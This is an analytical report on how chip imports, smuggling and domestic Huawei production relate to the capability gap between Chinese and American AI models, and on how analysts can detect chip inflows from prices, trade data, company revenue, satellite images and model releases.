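| November 2022 to October 2023 | A800s and H800s, number unknown | Yi-34B (November 2023) | Yi-34B 117, GPT-4 126 |
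| 2024 to April 2025 | H20s worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents, plus smuggled chips | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) | V3 133, o1 143 |
| April to July 2025 | A wave of smuggling, about 44,000 H100-equivalents in press reports | Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B (both July) | Qwen3-235B 146, Grok 4 147 |
| August to December 2025 | More smuggled chips, growing Huawei output | Kimi K2 Thinking (November), DeepSeek-V3.2 (December) | V3.2 146, Gemini 3 Pro 153 |
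| January to July 2026 | Mostly Huawei chips | Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4 (both April), GLM-5.2 (June), Kimi K3 (July) | K2.6 152, GPT-5.4 Pro 158 |
| August to November 2026 | The first H200s, perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 | GLM-5.3 (August), DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (September), GLM-5.4 (November) | no figure |

Chinese models improved fastest in the first half of 2025. Between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, the Chinese score rose by nearly 13 points in seven months, and the American lead shrank from about 10 points to 2. H20 chips had been arriving since 2024, so the timing is consistent with a capability jump from these imports.

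Extra training compute explains little of the 13-point gain from V3 to Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10²⁴. That 45% increase is worth about 2 points. Kimi K2 took slightly less compute than V3 and still scored 7 points higher. Much of the rest of Qwen3's gain probably came from reasoning training, since this version of Qwen3 is a reasoning model and V3 is not. American open-weight models also improved quickly. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 131 in April 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that took about as much compute as Qwen3-235B, scored 141 in August. This comparison covers only two models, from different companies, but it suggests that reasoning training helped both Chinese and American developers.

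The H20s may still have contributed, because they suit reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek didn't need a large inflow of chips for reinforcement learning, since Epoch AI's compute estimate for the May 2025 version of R1 is only about a fifth higher than its estimate for V3.

The smuggling wave of mid-2025 was too small to have a measurable effect on the capability gap. Even if China had only 1 million H100-equivalents at the time, another 44,000 would have added the equivalent of less than a week of frontier progress.

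Smuggling and Huawei's factories together added about a million H100-equivalents in 2025, probably doubling China's stock. Chinese models still went from 2 points behind in July to 7 behind in December. A doubling is worth only about three months of frontier progress, but without it the gap would probably have widened more.

It is too early to judge the effect of the H200s that China admitted in August 2026. If a laboratory needs six to nine months to produce a model with them, the first results should appear between February and May 2027. Kimi K3 looked like a jump when it came out in July, before the imports began. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month and ninth by mid-September, after newer American models had overtaken it.

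### Why measures of the gap disagree

A gap in months usually means how long ago the best American or closed model matched the level of the model being tested. Epoch AI measures this gap with its index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes two narrower measures from the autumn.

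| Measure | Models compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight and best overall, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and American models | 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 |
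| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 |

Part of the disagreement is statistical. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it refitted the index many times to random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of these comparisons. This low threshold favors the open model. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average gap grew from four months to six.

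The choice of questions matters as much. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, chose them before seeing the results and gave each field equal weight. Two of the nine used questions that developers could not have trained on. V4-Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months older, whereas in DeepSeek's own published results it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older.

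V4-Pro did worst on the tests missing from DeepSeek's report. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, it scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. More generally, the article *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private ones.

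Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a poor set-up there can lower the scores. CAISI ran V4-Pro on rented H200s and B200s and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result, so a poor set-up probably doesn't explain the eight-month gap CAISI found.

The measured gap also depends on the skill tested. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours. In that exercise, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than another model seven months older. UK AISI gives this second result less weight because it comes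 from fewer tests.

The measures differ on whether the gap is growing. UK AISI's gap has narrowed from its earlier estimate, which was between 6 and 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's gap on the general index widened from three months to four.

A gap measured in months can also miss a sudden American advance. GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4-Pro but didn't change V4-Pro's lag, which depends on when an American model first reached V4-Pro's level. On CAISI's scale, V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task were about a third of Opus 4.6's and less than a tenth of GPT-5.5's. UK AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large advances in hacking that GPT-5.5 and another American model made in April.

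Kimi K3 didn't match the best American models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't give the gap in months, but it reports test results. K3 never gained full control of the program when tested on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated network attack, K3 completed 17 steps on average, fewer than the best American models' 28.5 but clearly more than GLM-5.2's 11.

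Percentage gaps are the least useful measure for forecasting. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found in October 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models had shrunk from 9% in May to 3%. The 3% figure comes from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. It doesn't show how long DeepSeek would need to gain the remaining 2.3 points, or how the two models would compare on harder questions.

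For forecasting jumps, using the same measure before and after an inflow matters more than finding the best one. Comparing Epoch AI's estimate of a three-month gap in 2025 with CAISI's estimate of eight months in 2026 would suggest that the gap had nearly tripled, but much of the difference comes from their using different tests.

### Why both sides cite DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. Opponents of export controls argued that the controls had failed and that laboratories didn't need huge numbers of the best chips. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained on good American chips bought before Washington closed a loophole.

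CSIS mostly takes the second view. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year when A800s and H800s were legal, though that figure includes chips with little use in AI. The modified chips were so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling. American officials knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working, but they didn't change it until October 2023. V3, the basis for R1, came out 14 months later. On this account, R1 was a delayed effect of the first inflow in the table.

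But DeepSeek might have managed without the H800s. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. That many A100s equal about 3,200 H800s by the processing score in the export rules, more than the 2,048 in V3's cluster. The A100s can't do the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used, and the fund needed some of them for trading, so training V3 on them would have been slower and harder. Even so, the H800 loophole looks less decisive than CSIS suggests. Access to good chips still mattered, since A100s were the world's best AI chips when High-Flyer bought them, and only four other Chinese companies had as many.

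V3's efficiency was also closer to the existing trend than the market reaction implied. It took about a sixth of the compute of GPT-4, which was 21 months older. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer could match GPT-4 after 21 months with about a seventh of the compute. V3 scored 7 points higher than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend but not far ahead. CSIS similarly says that the surprise was where the advance came from.

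DeepSeek showed that a laboratory with a few thousand good chips can come within months of the frontier. Forecasting a jump requires an estimate of how much better its models would have been with 50,000 chips in the same training run, which DeepSeek's results couldn't provide.

### What a steady gap can mean

A steady gap under export controls could mean that compute matters less than the controls' supporters claim, or that something else has been making up for the missing chips.

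DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier grew only a little even though its training compute grew more slowly, which suggests that something else made up for the shortfall. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to train as V3 and came out 16 months later, so DeepSeek's training compute grew about 2.2-fold a year, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. CSIS judged DeepSeek's early 2025 models to be level with American models from mid-2024, and CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency, grows 15-fold a year at the frontier. To keep pace, DeepSeek would have needed to become nearly seven times as efficient every year, compared with the common estimate of threefold.

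This calculation is rough because it mainly counts pretraining. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. If Chinese laboratories made a similar shift, their total training compute grew faster than the pretraining figures show.

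DeepSeek's engineers may simply have been very good. The other popular explanation is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

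K3's weakness at hacking is some evidence against Moonshot's denial of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a developer that relied on copying them would get few good examples. The evidence is weak, though, because Moonshot may have put less work into K3's hacking ability.

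If copying explains most of the steady gap, we can learn little from past inflows about the effect of a future one, because a copier's lag depends mainly on how quickly it can collect and use each new model's answers.

Rented chips also hide the effect of compute. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times. Its models can therefore improve after it gains compute that import and smuggling figures don't include. Such an inflow could have contributed substantially to Kimi K3's capabilities.

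Inflows are also too easy to match with releases after the fact. China has received chips by some route every year since 2022, and a model can appear anywhere from six months to more than a year after an inflow. Almost any good Chinese model therefore follows some inflow by a plausible interval.

A sudden loss of compute may be easier to study, and the American limits on remote access from November 2026 could cause one. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could then slip to mid-2027. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

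But American companies have been blocking distillation at the same time. Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of those safeguards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation should delay intermediate updates first, because it hurts post-training, while losing remote compute should hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

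The effects should also differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers. If compute is the main constraint, those two should lose ground to DeepSeek during 2027. If copying matters more, the companies that relied on it most should slow down, wherever their chips are. Some operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, so any delay before then is more likely to come from the distillation safeguards or ordinary engineering problems than from lost access to chips.

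## Detecting an inflow

In hindsight, an analyst can credit almost any good Chinese model to some earlier delivery of chips. To avoid this bias, the analyst has to establish from other evidence that a delivery happened, and when, before looking at the models. The table lists the main signals in the order they usually appear.

| Signal | What it shows | When it appears | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
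| Export licences | The most that a seller may legally ship | Before delivery, if anyone publishes them | Most of the chips may never arrive |
| Grey-market prices | How scarce chips are inside the country | Within days | Dealers quote prices at which nobody buys, and demand moves prices too |
| Customs data | The value of equipment crossing a border | Usually one or two months after shipment | Product codes mix AI servers with other equipment |
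| Company filings | The seller's revenue | Three weeks to four months after a sale | Revenue doesn't show where the chips are or whether they run |
| Satellite images | The cooling and power of large data centres | Months or years after construction starts | The chips inside are invisible |
| Model releases | The compute in one training run | Six months or more after delivery | Better methods can look like more chips |

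Export licences are in principle the earliest sign of an inflow, but the American records for December 2025 to May 2026 became public only in November 2026, after the licensed shipments had started and stopped. Because Beijing let in so few of the approved chips, such records are mainly useful for setting an upper limit on legal imports.

### Grey-market prices

If many chips enter a country, dealers there should have to lower their prices. The available prices for Nvidia hardware have mostly gone up.

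| Date | Hardware | Price |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Board with eight H200s, in Europe | $273,000 |
| July 2025 | System with eight B200s, in China | 3 to 3.5 million yuan (up to $489,000) |
| January 2026 | Server with eight H200s, in China | About $330,000 |
| October 2026 | Server with eight H200s, in China | Over 6 million yuan ($900,000) |
| October 2026 | Blackwell server, in China | Over 20 million yuan ($3 million) |

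The European price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese businessman shows off sanctions-busting NVIDIA AI GPUs he bought*. The B200 price, about 50% above American prices, comes from a Financial Times investigation that TGRT Haber's *ABD'den Çin'e kaçırıldı! Değeri tam 1 milyar dolar* summarises in Turkish. The January price was 50% above Nvidia's list price for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. The October prices are from the Reuters report carried by CNA. The two Blackwell prices may be for different machines, so they don't prove a sixfold rise, but the H200 prices are fairly comparable.

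An H200 server in October therefore cost about four times the January list price. That price would be unlikely during a large inflow. It also suggests that dealers didn't expect the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to cross the border soon, because few buyers would pay that much for servers that were about to become plentiful.

Chip prices in China depend on demand as well as supply. If Chinese companies suddenly wanted twice as many chips, prices could rise even during an inflow. Prices could also fall without an inflow, for example if buyers moved to newer chips or became afraid of inspectors. A better signal is the premium Chinese buyers pay over the price of the same server elsewhere, since worldwide demand and memory costs affect both prices.

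Quoted prices can also be much higher than sale prices. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that two H200 cards cost 437,350 yuan each in a university tender on 21 October. Eight cards at that price would cost 3.5 million yuan, but the server offered that month was priced at more than 6 million. The server's other parts probably don't account for the 2.5 million yuan difference.

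### The Malaysian trade gap

Each shipment between two countries should appear in the trade records of both, so comparing the two sets of records, known as mirror trade data, can reveal goods that one side has missed. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026 and called it consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

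Two ordinary causes of mismatch are too small to explain this. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters don't, but even a 10% difference would only raise $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January also have little effect on a two-year total.

Re-exports are a better innocent explanation. An importing country normally records where a product was made, while an exporting country records where it is going. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore who sells it on to China, China counts an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia counts an export to Singapore. Malaysia may also leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone. An analyst can test for re-exports by looking for the missing $3.2 billion in Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong.

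The two countries may also file the same machine under different product codes. The Federal Reserve paper *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* shows how much this can matter by comparing Taiwan's exports to the United States with American imports from Taiwan under three codes that cover servers, graphics processors and parts.

| Product code, January to July 2025 | American imports from Taiwan | Taiwanese exports to the United States |
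|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
| 8471.80 | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
| All three | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

For single codes, one country's figure is 1.4 to 3.7 times the other's, but the totals differ by only 3.5%, so the $24 billion gap in the second row can be explained without smuggling. The same could be true of the Malaysian gap if Malaysia's missing exports are recorded under a neighbouring code.

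Smugglers can also use a different customs code to hide servers. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers that a smuggling ring had declared as electrical components in a free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The shipment was worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 per server, and officials linked it to a ring behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. If the 30 servers had reached China, Malaysia would not have recorded them as server exports, while a Chinese importer could have declared them correctly.

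Recorded imports without matching exports are the best reason to suspect smuggling. A smuggler in Malaysia has to hide the chips from Nvidia, American investigators and, since 2025, Malaysian officials who require permits. The buyer in China had much less reason to hide them in 2024 and 2025, because Chinese law didn't forbid them. Smuggling should therefore leave this pattern, but transit trade can leave it too, so the pattern is consistent with smuggling without proving it.

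At the prices Epoch AI used for chips smuggled in 2025, $3.2 billion would buy about 77,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a fifth of Epoch's estimate of all the computing power smuggled in those two years.

Individual shipment records are more convincing than national totals but cover far less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says its counts almost certainly understate diversion because they include only chips that the documents name. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the researchers found $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips routed through countries including Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2022 to 2025, which is 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. A single Hong Kong company accounted for $8.7 million in one day in March 2025. Some records of expensive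 shipments gave no weight or freight cost and listed a suspiciously round value.

Serial numbers can establish where a particular machine came from, though slowly. In late November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced the rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had legally delivered the rack as a sample about a year earlier, with export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations.

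The mirror comparison will probably work less well from 2026. Beijing now restricts H200 imports, so buyers have a reason to disguise them on arrival. If smugglers hide a shipment at both ends, it leaves no gap between export and import records. Nvidia has also reportedly told manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three of its neighbours. A smaller gap in 2027 could therefore mean less smuggling, a new route or better concealment.

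### Epoch AI's import explorer

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that tracks how AI compute has been distributed among countries since 2022, using customs records from around the world and estimates of domestic production. Unlike a single mirror comparison, it covers many routes at once, so analysts can check a fall in shipments to one country against a rise elsewhere.

The amount of computing power a country adds is a better sign of a capability jump than its share of the world total, which responds poorly to an inflow. If China has 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, another 50,000 raise its share from 10% to 10.2%. The share can even fall during a large inflow, because the rest of the world is buying so much. Suppose the world adds 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly what Nvidia and China's factories are expected to make, and China gets 1.1 million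 from its own factories plus 600,000 H200s. China's stock then grows by 85%, but its share drops to 8.4%.

Unrecorded movements can also make chips appear to be in the wrong country. If a server enters Malaysia openly and leaves for China under a false description, customs records alone will still show it in Malaysia unless it is declared on arrival in China.

### Nvidia's revenue and the Hong Kong stockpile

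Company accounts offer an independent check on reported quantities, because dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates AMD's sales this way. The result is accurate only if the price is. The paper puts the MI325X at $10,000 to $20,000, so the same revenue could mean twice as many chips at the lower price as at the higher one.

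For the H200, the January grey-market price provides a starting point. A server at $330,000 was 50% above list, so the list price was $220,000, or $27,500 per chip. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, which makes

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,500 ≈ 87,000 chips

The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would be worth $16.5 billion at that price, almost seven times as much.

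No reasonable chip price accounts for the gap. The European board's price works out to $34,000 per chip, which would reduce the count to 70,000. C4ADS found Chinese research institutions paying $1.7 million for 56 chips, or about $30,000 each. The true price could also be lower than $27,500, because a server contains parts that Nvidia doesn't sell. But to sell 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion, Nvidia would have had to charge $4,000 each, less than the roughly $6,000 that You and colleagues say it costs to make a B200.

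Earlier sales don't add many chips either. Licensed sales in the previous quarter were under 1% of data-centre revenue, according to Business Today. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the latest quarter and lower in the one before, so those sales came to less than $1.1 billion. Sales from the two quarters together would cover at most about 126,000 H200s. Probably 30,000 to 60,000 of those reached the mainland, so tens of thousands could be waiting in Hong Kong, but not hundreds of thousands.

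Three explanations could plausibly reconcile the figures. One is that Nvidia may still own most of the chips. A company normally books a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips that buyers will accept only after Beijing approves them could remain in Nvidia's inventory. But CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia left licensed Hopper products out of its sales forecast. If it owned $16.5 billion of chips in Hong Kong, it evidently didn't expect to sell them soon.

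Other companies may have sold the chips. Nvidia supplies server makers and distributors, and it reports revenue by the customer's billing address, not the goods' destination. A distributor could have bought H200s in 2024 or 2025 and sent them to Hong Kong later. But the stockpile would then be nearly a third of the 2 million H200s that CNAS thought Nvidia had ever sold, and the distributor would have had to get a licence or have the chips smuggled.

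The Reuters report may also be wrong. By May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of just under 580,000 Nvidia chips to China, close to the report's figure of 600,000. Reuters' sources may have counted the chips that companies had permission to buy instead of chips in warehouses. Nobody has confirmed this, but it requires fewer coincidences than the other explanations.

Trade and tax records could settle whether a large inflow occurred. A stockpile worth $16.5 billion is 1.75 times what China and Hong Kong together imported in July 2025 under the Federal Reserve's three product codes, so it should be visible in Hong Kong's customs data. Licensed H200s also pass through the United States and incur a 25% duty, which would be about $4.1 billion on 600,000 chips and about $600 million on 87,000.

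AMD's accounts deserve the same attention. The American records list at least 300,000 AMD chips for China. At the prices given by You and colleagues, these would bring in $3 billion to $6 billion, compared with just over $5 billion from all of AMD's AI chips in 2024.

### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Satellite images can sometimes show whether anyone has switched the chips on, which filings can't. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

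The estimate starts with the cooling equipment outside the buildings. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of this equipment limits how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI converts cooling capacity into megawatts, then uses the efficiency of the chips it thinks are inside, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, to convert megawatts into computing power. It also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the wider Horinger development zone.

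Epoch AI checks whether a building is running by looking for spinning fans in satellite images. The camera typically records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears.

| Image | What it showed | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 finished, with fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1, a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
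| May 2026 | Building 4 finished, with fans turning and cars outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 finished, with fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |

The estimate nearly doubled between May and August because Epoch AI counts a building only once it appears to be working. The servers probably went in more gradually. A chart of such estimates will therefore show sudden jumps even when a company installs chips steadily.

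The occupancy rate is a large source of error. If only half the racks were full, the site would have about 53,000 H100-equivalents, and if 95% were, it would have about 101,000. Companies may also install spare cooling. The type of chip matters even more, and satellite images can't show it. H200 servers in the same buildings, drawing the same 170 megawatts, would provide about 136,000 H100-equivalents. At Horinger, it is fairly safe to assume the chips are Huawei's because Huawei owns the site. For a larger site nearby, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents from 221 megawatts, also assuming Huawei chips, but describes ByteDance only as their possible owner and user.

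Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Using the 136,000 figure would raise Horinger's share to only 12%. The conclusion that Horinger is small by American standards is therefore more certain than the estimate of 81,000, because it holds under any of these assumptions.

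The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on what companies disclose about their sites. The images work best for detecting new construction, and so for detecting slow inflows. A laboratory that installs 100,000 H200s in an empty building with power already connected could release a model in six months, and the images might show little except fans starting to turn. A company's first 10,000 H200s need only about 12 megawatts, so they could fit in part of an existing site.

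### What a model release reveals

A developer that publishes a model's weights reveals its size, and many also publish how much text they trained it on. The usual approximation then gives the compute:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which required 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million hours on H800s, which would have produced 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations at peak speed. The chips therefore ran at about a third of their peak. That is a normal rate for a large training run, so the two disclosures support each other. A rate of 5% or 90% would have suggested that one of them was wrong.

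The same arithmetic gives the number of chips a run needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, which 3,200 H200s could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Several Chinese companies had that many good chips long before any H200s arrived, so V4-Pro isn't evidence of an inflow. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 H200s for the same 90 days. If a Chinese laboratory disclosed a run that large, it would be good evidence that it had gained access to a lot of chips.

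Published figures for training compute wouldn't show where the chips were. A company can train a model in Malaysia and release it in Beijing. A laboratory that used smuggled chips has a reason not to name them, and one that wants official favour has a reason to emphasise its Chinese chips. The figures usually leave out experiments and failed runs, and often most of the reinforcement learning. Developers of closed models may disclose nothing.

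The price of using a model is a weaker sign of an inflow. A laboratory with too few chips may charge more or limit how much customers can use, and one that has just received a delivery can afford to cut prices. But DeepSeek's V4 needs 73% fewer operations per token than V3.2 on very long documents, so DeepSeek could have cut its prices for that work without any new chips. A company can also sell below cost to win customers.

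### Combining the signals

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of a large inflow in a given half-year. A signal that appears in 80% of half-years with a large inflow and 20% of those without one raises the probability to 31%. A second, independent signal of the same quality raises it to 64%, and a third to 88%. If all three signals come from the same Reuters source, the probability stays at 31%. These rates are invented, but they show why a price, a revenue figure and a satellite image together are stronger evidence than a dozen articles about one stockpile.

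Estimating in advance what a large inflow would look like also helps. For example, 200,000 H200s arriving over six months would equal a tenth of China's stock at the end of 2025, and is about the most that Beijing was reportedly willing to allow in. Nvidia would receive about $5.5 billion and the US government $1.4 billion in duty. The chips would fill 25,000 servers, which would draw 250 megawatts before cooling, three times as much as Horinger's Building 5.

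The chips would add about $0.9 billion a month to customs data, which is easy to miss because monthly totals can change by much more. Under the Federal Reserve's three codes, imports by China and Hong Kong rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $12.1 billion in April. Buyers may have been stocking up on H20s before the American ban that April, but the codes cover too many products for the totals to prove it.

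| What the evidence shows | Reasonable conclusion | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Only licences, orders or building plans | No inflow yet | Approved chips that never ship |
| A surge of imports into a neighbouring country | Too little to tell | The neighbour is building its own data centres |
| About $5 billion of sales to China in six months, with matching customs records | A large shipment has left the seller | The chips are waiting in Hong Kong |
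| The same, and a falling price premium on the mainland | A large legal inflow has probably occurred | Buyers have lost interest in that chip |
| A mirror gap that survives a check of other codes and routes, plus seizures or traced serial numbers | Substantial smuggling, of uncertain size | Transit trade alongside a few real smuggling cases |
| New data-centre power, but no sign of imports | Probably domestic chips | A company has moved old chips to a new site |
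| Evidence of deliveries, plus new power or a disclosed run of 10²⁶ operations | A large inflow has occurred and a developer is using it | The developer trained on rented chips abroad |

By these standards, the evidence up to November 2026 suggests a small legal inflow of H200s. Nvidia's licensed sales over its latest two quarters were less than two-thirds of what the 200,000-chip case would require, and the mainland price had tripled. The evidence for smuggling through Malaysia is stronger, but it concerns a flow spread over two years.

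Malaysia has also produced the clearest example of an ambiguous surge. In the first four months of 2025, it imported $6.45 billion of hardware from Taiwan, more than in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* describes this hardware as graphics processors. Some observers took the surge as a sign of smuggling to China. Some of the hardware may well have gone there, but China recorded only $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years. Even if all of these servers had come from the four months' imports, over 40% of the hardware would have stayed in Malaysia or left by another route. Companies were building data centres in Malaysia and had reason to buy early, because new American limits on exports to the country were due in May.

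Plans also cause false alarms. DeepSeek's reported order of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs could be mistaken for a huge increase in training compute. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek intends to use the chips to serve customers and has no current plans to train on them, and the timetable depends on Huawei's production.
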